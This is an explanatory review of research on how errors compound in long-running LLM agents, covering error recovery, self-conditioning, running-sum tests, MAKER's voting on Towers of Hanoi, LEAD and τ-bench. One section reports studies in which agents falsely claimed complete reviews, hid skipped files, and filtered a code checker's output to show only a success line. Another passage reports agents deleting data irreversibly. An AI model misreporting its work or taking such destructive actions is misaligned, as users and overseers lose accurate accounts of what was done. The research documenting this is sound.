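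Noticing a mistake was quite different from recovering from it. In software repair, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. Failing tests and error messages showed them what to fix even when their own reasoning didn't. In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the feedback, although the tasks differed in other ways too. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of those runs, a deviation was flagged but no response removed it.

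Errors also clustered. In the terminal tasks, 5.3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1% of those that followed a wrong one. In software repair, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. This contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, though part of the effect may come from some tasks being harder than others.

These figures also show that the recovery rate r in the on-track and off-track model has to measure more than whether the step after a mistake is correct. In terminal tasks, that step was correct 41.9% of the time. If each of these steps counted as a recovery, the model would predict that an agent is on track for about 89% of its steps, which is hard to reconcile with agents solving only 19% of tasks after a mistake. A step can be correct while the effects of an earlier mistake, such as a deleted file or a false belief, remain. Reflexion avoids some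 of these effects by resetting the environment before each attempt, but a deployed agent often can't do that. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs, such as deleting data to free disk space, and three-quarters of them were irreversible.

A separate model isn't automatically a reliable reviewer either. The best of six strong models from several companies found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, but the models made opposite errors. On software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs but also wrongly flagged about 55% of the successful ones, which an agent that reworked every flagged run would redo unnecessarily. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only about 17% of the successful runs, but caught just 32% of the failures.

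Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on the human labels and used it to choose among several finished attempts. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, without retraining the agents. Because Scout doesn't edit attempts, it can't spoil a good one, though it can still choose a bad one instead. Scout needs training data, and the gain was larger on terminal tasks, which supplied most of it.

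### Reviews that agents didn't finish

A review can also fail because the agent skips some of what it was supposed to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

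In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Smyth and colleagues compared each final report with the record of tool calls. The agent falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. False claims and omissions together made up 59% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5, the lowest share of any model, and 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, the highest.

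Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the material. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, but 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew the rest still needed checking.

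Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of complete reviews but didn't make the incomplete ones more honest. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of those still hid the gap. The 67.9% comes from only five jobs, which Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so it isn't a rate for ordinary work.

An agent can also give a false report after running a real check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the inaccurate claims it examined overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent ran a code checker but filtered the output to show only the line "Checked 236 files", which can appear even when the checker finds problems. A later check found a formatting error. A harness can catch some of these failures without relying on a model's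 judgment, by comparing the list of required files with the files the agent opened and by keeping the checker's full output.

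## A running-sum experiment: does the error rate stay constant?

The simplest account of compounding assumes that an agent is as likely to err at step 100 as at step 1. Rahman and colleagues found that errors cluster in real agent runs, but part of that could be because some tasks are harder than others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed this complication by having models add one number to a running total at each step, so that every step was equally easy. Models that answered directly erred more often as the run went on, partly because their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect, although a later experiment found something similar on harder problems.

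### Three turns of the task

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. To measure execution alone, they give the model a prompt containing a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and returns the new total. The model needs no outside knowledge because the dictionary is in the prompt, and no plan because the words arrive in order.

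| Turn | Word | Number | Correct total | A run with one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 |

The words and numbers come from the paper's example prompt, but the mistake is invented. The run in the last column is wrong from turn 2 onwards, but its third answer is a correct update, since 67 − 64 is 3. Sinha and colleagues therefore use two scores. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the update at a given turn is correct, even if the total before it was wrong. Task accuracy is the share in which every update so far has been correct. If turn accuracy falls, the model is making new mistakes more often, not just carrying an old one forward.

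### From step accuracy to horizon length

The horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls below a chosen level, s. Under the simple compounding formula, a run of H steps is error-free with probability p^H. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H · ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table rounds H up to a whole step.

| Accuracy per step, p | Falls below 50% at | Falls below 80% at | Falls below 95% at |
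|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 23 steps | 6 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 224 steps | 52 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 2,232 steps | 513 steps |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds 624 steps to the 50% horizon. The next improvement, to 99.99%, is a tenth as large but adds about ten times as many steps. When accuracy p is close to 1, the horizon grows by roughly ln(2)/(1 − p)² steps per unit of accuracy, so the same small gain adds about a hundred times as many steps at 99.9% as at 99%.

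LeCun used this formula to argue that long outputs are hopeless, because at a fixed accuracy the chance of success shrinks towards zero as the output gets longer. Sinha and colleagues instead fix the chance of success and show that the feasible length grows without limit as accuracy improves. Both conclusions follow from the algebra. The second explains how progress can look slow on tests of single steps while the tasks that models can finish get much longer.

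The formula also implies that a run with a 95% chance of success can be only about a thirteenth as long as one with a 50% chance.

### Near-perfect first steps and short runs

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but task accuracy fell quickly, and even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was below 50% within 15 turns. If a model's turn accuracy stayed at 99%, its task accuracy would not fall below 50% until turn 69. To fall below 50% by turn 15, a model has to average less than 95.5% per turn, so Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate after its first turn. The measured turn accuracy did fall as the runs went on.

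The models stayed near perfect when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total. It declined fastest when they also had to look up each number. Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long, simple tasks can be failures of execution, and that researchers have often mistaken them for an inability to reason.

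In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that a model produces a wrong token when small errors in attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier text, add up past a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has only two parameters, which they interpret as a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on various repetitive tasks, with some exceptions.

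Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, although their first-turn accuracy was hardly better. A test with one question per run would have missed most of this difference.

### What earlier errors do to later ones

Accuracy per turn could fall because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long each time, so any difference had to come from the errors in it.

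With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Larger models lost less accuracy, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) remained almost perfect. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for these three models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

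Their explanation is that training rewards a model for predicting the likeliest continuation of a text, and after a column of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency lets a model pick up a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions and found more literal imitation. When the context contained wrong answers and the models also chose wrongly, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time.

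It is harder to tell how often this happens in working agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because they looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, and an agent can also do that when it fails to produce a better action.

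### What reasoning before the answer changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the altered-history test on Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, after reinforcement learning had trained them to reason before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Two likely reasons are that the training rewarded correct results instead of likely continuations, and that the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

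Prompting alone didn't have this effect. When Sinha and colleagues asked Gemma3 models to think step by step and gave them a history of worked reasoning that contained errors, accuracy still fell as the errors increased.

A running total gives a model little to imitate except numbers. Wrong reasoning in the context may be harder to ignore, as Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found with 11 reasoning models in *Contextual Drag*. They put one or two failed solutions to a problem in the prompt, told each model to check them, and asked for a new solution. The table shows results on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

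| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

Qwen3-32B is from the same family as the thinking models that had ignored a history of wrong totals. The two strongest models lost little here and nothing on some of the other competitions. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that models solve only some of the time, where a bad example can do the most harm.

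Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy on most of the benchmarks. In Game of 24, where software can compare the structure of two answers, the new answers resembled the failed one more closely than answers written without seeing it. Reasoning therefore protects models from some errors in their context, and protects the best models well, but an agent's history contains plans and explanations as well as bare results.

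### Thousands of steps in one answer

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and searched for the longest list it could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

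These figures aren't comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, which were measured at a 50% success rate with a separate answer at every turn. If the error rate were constant and errors were never repaired, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 9,750 steps, and Claude's about one in 1,900. But a reasoning model can check its sums before it answers, so its error rate before checking may be higher.

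A model could also, in theory, learn to add numbers in parallel rather than one step at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried multiplying a chain of small matrices, which is thought to be inherently more sequential. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and reasoning again allowed much longer chains.

An agent with a code tool could total 2,176 numbers with one short program. The experiment matters for work that is hard to do with a program, such as judging whether each of 200 emails needs a reply. Sinha and colleagues also point out that the model has to execute reliably to call the right tools in the right order.

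There seem to be no published results on this test for 2026 frontier models. The blog post *AI Hedonic Treadmill* (2025) reran the original code over 500 steps with reasoning switched on. GLM-4 32B got 93% of runs fully correct, Grok-4-fast 75% and GPT-OSS-120B 49%, so the largest model didn't do best.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. It tested 15 open models on written procedures of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps, in which each step combined earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. Kimi-K2.5, the largest model, lost more than 55 percentage points. Many failures were missing answers or procedures cut short, rather than arithmetic errors. Accuracy also fell by about 24 points as the maximum distance between a step and the earlier results it used grew from one step to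 seven.

This decline can't show whether any single model's error rate rises or stays constant, because it averages models and procedures with very different error rates. If they all had the same constant error rate, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would imply about 0.02% at 95 steps, far below the actual 20%. The average stays higher because the easier combinations continue to succeed after the others have failed.

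### Step count or context length

If errors become more common during a run, a builder needs to know whether to shorten the context or reduce the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues tried shortening the context by showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past, but an agent planning a dinner would lose a guest's allergy if it was mentioned only in a turn that had been dropped.

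Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reached the opposite result on nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They kept account balances, tracked a variable, edited a string of text, or followed a hidden chain by calling a tool. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal then compared three ways of presenting the first three tasks:

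- In the ordinary version, instructions arrived one per turn and the whole history stayed visible.
- In the compressed version, the model saw only a recent part of the history and a record of the current state.
- In the single-prompt version, all the instructions arrived at once.

As the number of steps grew, success fell faster in the compressed version than in the ordinary one. In the single-prompt version, success started lower but fell at about the same rate as in the ordinary one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

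That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Compression removes information as well as shortening the context, so the experiment shows that losing useful history can hurt, but a long context could also do harm. The drop from 58% to 44% is also ambiguous. Mittal reports that accuracy rarely recovered after a first error, which would also happen if later steps inherited a wrong value. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each update separately.

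Mittal's figures also contain errors that make them less reliable. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models score near the maximum on two-step tool tasks, but the table shows seven. From an average accuracy of 61% per step, Mittal projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100. The stated formula gives about 2% at 8 steps (0.61^8) and almost zero at 100. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce such a slow decline, but Mittal describes a single rate. The models are mostly from 2024 or earlier, so their collapse within 16 tool calls doesn't show how current agents would perform.

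Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, offer a formula for an error rate that rises. Their main task was to rearrange a row of items into a target order by swapping neighbours. For GPT-4o, they fitted an error rate at step d of

e(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d

With a constant error rate of 2% per step, the chance of an error-free run would fall to one half at about 35 steps, but with the rising rate it falls to one half at about 22. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles rejected a constant rate, and an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. However, Guo and colleagues estimated the rates from final accuracy, and puzzles that need more swaps are also harder to solve, so part of the rise may reflect difficulty.

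They also cut the context window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 and found no change in its horizon. This is weak evidence about the effect of context length, because the model's reasoning was much shorter than 8,000 tokens. A more useful result for builders is that accuracy on the longer puzzles rose from 17–42% to 76–94% when the models could call a search program.

The altered-history test is still the clearest evidence on the question. Errors in the history did much harm to the largest models' performance, but when the history was correct, 100 turns and the text they added did little.

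### Cleaning up the history

If visible errors lead to more errors, a harness could ask the model to find and correct them. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the previous total at every turn. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing. They reasoned at excessive length and often failed at the check, sometimes by making arithmetic mistakes.

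A harness could instead rewrite the history to remove the error. In the running-sum task, that also fixes the problem, because the total exists only in the history. In most agent tasks, though, the wrong booking or database entry would still exist.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. They took 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong entry, and edited the history but left the grid unchanged. Then they let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue, and measured recovery as the share of correct final entries in the next two or three unfinished squares, which usually included the wrong one.

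| Change to the history | Recovery | Recovery in the comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| A note identifies the mistake and gives the correct entry | 66% | 51%, with an equally long note that gives no help |
| The history shows the agent saving the correct entry | 44% | 50%, with the original history |

Both edits put the correct entry in the context, but only the note helped. The rewritten history contained less to prompt the model to return to a square that seemed finished. The note also arrived as a user's message and left the wrong entry visible, so honesty may not explain the whole difference.

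A second experiment, on AppWorld, varied both the message in the agent's history and whether a database change had actually taken effect. When the change hadn't taken effect, agents that saw a success message finished 28% of tasks, compared with 45% for those that saw a failure message. When it had, agents that saw the success message finished 49%, compared with 38% for those that saw the failure message.

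Pakhomov and colleagues created these mismatches deliberately in AppWorld, but in AgentCE-Bench they also arose on their own. Agents declared the task finished in 1,074 of the original runs, and in 393 of those the grid still contained a wrong entry that the agent had saved and received confirmation for. A harness should therefore check that an error is gone from the grid, the database or the restaurant's bookings before removing it from the history. Until then, keeping a note about the mistake in the history is more useful than removing all trace of it.

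## MAKER: a million steps without an error

MAKER is a system that solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Researchers at Cognizant's AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built it in 2025 and ran it on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. The harness asked the model for one move at a time, repeated the request in several separate calls, and chose among the answers by vote. Such voting can make errors extremely rare without a more accurate model, but it fails when the answers share a mistake, as they did on another puzzle in 2026.

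### Apple's puzzle experiment

Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves, eight need 255, and 20 need more than a million. Adding disks makes the task much longer, but each move is hardly any harder.

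In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzle to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model had to write the whole list of moves in one answer. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in reasoning.

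Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test measured how much a model would write. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Some models stopped early and explained that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked for a short program instead of a list, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle in under 5,000 tokens, though in only a few trials. Lawsen also showed that River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, had no solution at the larger sizes. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped those sizes, but the models had already failed on smaller, solvable ones.

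Output limits can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests the models chose to stop. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in the 255-move puzzle usually came around move 40. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed around eight disks.

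Execution errors explain more of the results. The models could already write a correct program, so repeating the method in the prompt added no new information. Sinha and colleagues used running sums to draw the same distinction between planning and execution. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk run in which Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at step 23, continued for another 40 moves, and reported that it had finished.

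Newer models get further. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, GPT-5-mini on its own solved 73% of a set of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size. But a single call still has limits. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan had more than a hundred model variants count repeated symbols. The counts were exact up to some length, then suddenly became guesses, often round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Extra reasoning tokens didn't reliably increase that length.

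### One move per call

MAKER avoids long outputs by requesting only one move per call. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, every disk's current position, and a fixed strategy for puzzles with an even number of disks. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the harness copies both into the next prompt.

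With two disks, the whole process takes three calls. Disks on a peg appear from bottom to top.

| Call | Position in the prompt | Move the model returns | Position the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 2, 1; B: empty; C: empty | Disk 1 from A to B | A: 2; B: 1; C: empty |
| 2 | A: 2; B: 1; C: empty | Disk 2 from A to C | A: empty; B: 1; C: 2 |
| 3 | A: empty; B: 1; C: 2 | Disk 1 from B to C | A: empty; B: empty; C: 2, 1 |

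No call receives the full history, so earlier reasoning can't mislead the model. But a wrong position would go directly into the next prompt, and no later step is designed to detect it. In the on-track and off-track model, MAKER reduces the error rate e but does little to raise the recovery rate r.

The harness is therefore designed to remove errors before it accepts a move. It discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and requests a new one. To measure the effect of length, the researchers allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens in the first two voting rounds of the million-move run. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong in about one in a thousand short answers, but in about one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model misread the rules early on and then repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

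The format check also rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. This makes it a simple external check on the content, but it doesn't test whether the move is legal.

### Why voting makes errors rare

For each move, the harness keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule that Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) calls "first-to-ahead-by-k" voting. To calculate how often the vote picks the right answer, suppose that each sample is independently right with probability p and that all wrong samples give the same answer.

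Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) · p^w. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever the value of w. Every sequence won by the right answer has exactly one such counterpart, so the overall odds are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

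P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a model gets each step right with probability P, it finishes a task of s steps without an error with probability P^s. The table applies this to a model with P = 99%.

| Required lead, k | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run of 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
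| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising k by one makes the feasible task about 99 times longer, while improving the model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% without voting makes it only about ten times longer.

Assuming that there is only one possible wrong answer is cautious, because several wrong answers would split the vote and make the right one more likely to win. It is much less safe to assume that p is the same at every step and that samples err independently.

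### The million-move run

Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on random steps of the puzzle with known answers. Error rates changed little as the number of disks increased. Some small models without reasoning training did nearly as well as reasoning models and cost much less per call. Among the commercial models, o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest expected total cost, by thousands of dollars. The open model GPT-OSS-20B would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable.

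The researchers wanted a 95% chance of a perfect run. At one error in a thousand steps, the formula gives a 35% chance with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3, so they chose k = 3. That required at least 3.1 million model calls. The harness sampled three answers in parallel for every move and sampled more only when the answers differed. After the third round, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as expected from the theory, and the final solution had no errors.

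A single perfect run can't establish a 95% success rate. It is stronger evidence that voting works on this puzzle, because the run contained a million decisions and a wrong move at any of them would have spoiled the solution.

### How the cost grows

At 99% accuracy, a lead of three takes about 3.1 votes per move and a lead of four about 4.1. Raising the lead from three to four uses a third more calls and raises the chance of a perfect million-step run from 36% to 99%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s · ln(s). Doubling the length of the task slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Votes on the same move can run in parallel, but the moves must run in order.

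Larger subtasks cost more because the harness compares whole answers. If each move is right with probability p, a call that makes m moves gets them all right with probability p^m, and longer answers match one another less often. In the researchers' model, this multiplies the cost by about 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per move, the cost is 9% higher for ten moves per call than for one, 2.7 times as high for a hundred, and about 23,000 times as high for a thousand.

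This calculation assumes that the price of a call is proportional to the number of moves in it. But each MAKER prompt repeats the rules and the strategy, so making a few moves per call might be cheaper than making one.

### When the samples share a mistake

Voting lowers accuracy on a step where the most common answer is wrong, and one such step can make a task of any length fail. Suppose 40% of samples on a step are right and the rest give the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins 23% of the time if the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time if it needs a lead of ten.

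The researchers looked for repeated errors by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps. No step went wrong both times. But with about ten errors per run, this rules out only a strong tendency for errors to repeat. In the full run, the first two samples for a step were both wrong more often than if errors were independent. Discarding long or malformed answers removed some of these cases.

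Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The third peg had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top, but some samples read the list backwards and moved disk 13 onto the peg. They gave different final positions for disk 13, so the harness split their votes between two wrong answers, and the right move won.

A few lines of code would have rejected both wrong answers, because disk 13 can't go on top of disk 2. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes MAKER's repeated random samples from a deterministic check. Such a check, like the ones that rejected invalid travel plans, still works when every sample makes the same illegal move.

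Voting can be much more accurate when the wrong answers differ from one another. In an example from *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), a model is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% of the time, and gives no answer in the remaining 10%. After 16 calls, the most common answer is right in 7.4% of cases if all the wrong answers are identical, but in 88.7% if they are spread evenly over 32 alternatives.

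### A puzzle where voting failed

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested single-move calls on Checkers Jumping, another puzzle from the Apple paper. A row has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The two colours must swap places by sliding into the gap or jumping over a checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even the longest solutions in these tests were thousands of times shorter than MAKER's.

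Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the error rate exceeded 50%. In those cases, the models usually chose the right move but wrote the new position incorrectly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to drop one checker from a long row of identical ones, and further votes repeated the mistake.

LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, first samples a move n times and accepts it if all the answers agree. Otherwise, it prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the previous one. Each sequence includes a prediction for the disputed move, which LEAD counts as a vote until one prediction leads by three. It ignores any sequence that contradicts a move already accepted.

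Starting earlier helps because a step that is hard at the start of an answer may be easier later in the answer. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when two moves earlier.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | o4-mini with voting, lead of three | o4-mini with LEAD | Tokens, voting and LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
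| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% | 1.0 and 3.8 million |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% | 1.3 and 5.6 million |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% | 1.5 and 7.0 million |

LEAD can still fail when all the first samples agree on a wrong move. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 on the 17-checker puzzle that Pushkin and Abbé increased the first round to 70 samples. LEAD then solved the puzzle in 80% of runs, but used about 21 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

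These results show that voting alone isn't enough, but they are a weaker test of MAKER as a whole because the voting baseline didn't discard suspicious answers. MAKER's format check rejects a position with a missing disk. A similar rule for checkers would reject a row with a missing checker, the main error on o4-mini's hardest steps. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding answers would catch systematic errors in general, and it wouldn't catch a wrong position that looks valid.

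Using several different models might also help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps were largely different for each model. On other tasks, though, the models' errors may overlap more. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which different models frequently agreed on the same wrong answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes such agreement partly to shared training data and the wording of prompts.

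### Tasks without a fixed recipe

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle suits MAKER unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, the prompt contained everything relevant to the next move, and software could compare answers exactly. Cognizant describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names creative reasoning as the next step.

The researchers took a first step in that direction with multiplication. GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, voted on the proposals, solved the parts, and voted again on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The model had to find the steps itself, but every problem still had one exact answer.

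Systems for less regular work divide it into larger pieces. The coding workflow in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) gives small, bounded tasks to fresh agents so that an early mistake doesn't build up in one agent's context. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) argues that smaller subtasks are individually more reliable, but that dividing the work too finely adds delay and more points of failure, so its method also merges subtasks when that lowers the expected cost.

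Writing the subtasks can itself be slow. MAKER fills in the same template a million times, but *APWA* (2026) notes that a model may need several seconds to describe one new subtask. APWA therefore has the model write a template that software can fill in many times, which works only if the subtasks are alike.

Working one step at a time isn't always best, even on a puzzle. On the larger checkers puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when Pushkin and Abbé let it make as many moves as it could before restarting from the latest position. Some hard steps could then come in the middle of an answer, where it handled them better.

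Ordinary agent tasks also break the assumption that the prompt contains the true state. If a restaurant's website shows last year's menu, every call that reads it may recommend the same unsafe dish to the guest with the allergy. The vote could be unanimous, and sampling more answers wouldn't help, because the missing information has to come from the restaurant.

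## τ-bench and METR's time horizon: repeated attempts and longer tasks

τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent handles the same customer-service request several times. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a given probability. Both measures help to show whether agents fail through bad luck along the way or because some tasks are beyond them. Retrying and voting, as in MAKER, can overcome bad luck but not a fixed inability. The results point to a mixture. Among tasks that take people about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

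### A customer, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two companies, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. In each task, GPT-4 plays a customer and follows written instructions that the agent can't see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

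The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's records, and a policy document with the company's rules. Software enforces some of the rules; for example, it rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself, such as a baggage allowance that depends on membership status and cabin class. It can take up to 30 actions, each of which is a tool call or a message to the customer.

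When the conversation ends, a script compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed, such as the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, so it can't pass by claiming to have made a return that isn't in the records. But it can pass after breaking a rule, such as by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm, because the database ends up the same.

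### Two agents with the same average

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Pass^k distinguishes an agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others from one that has a 50% chance on every task, even though both average 50%.

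| Agent | One attempt | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

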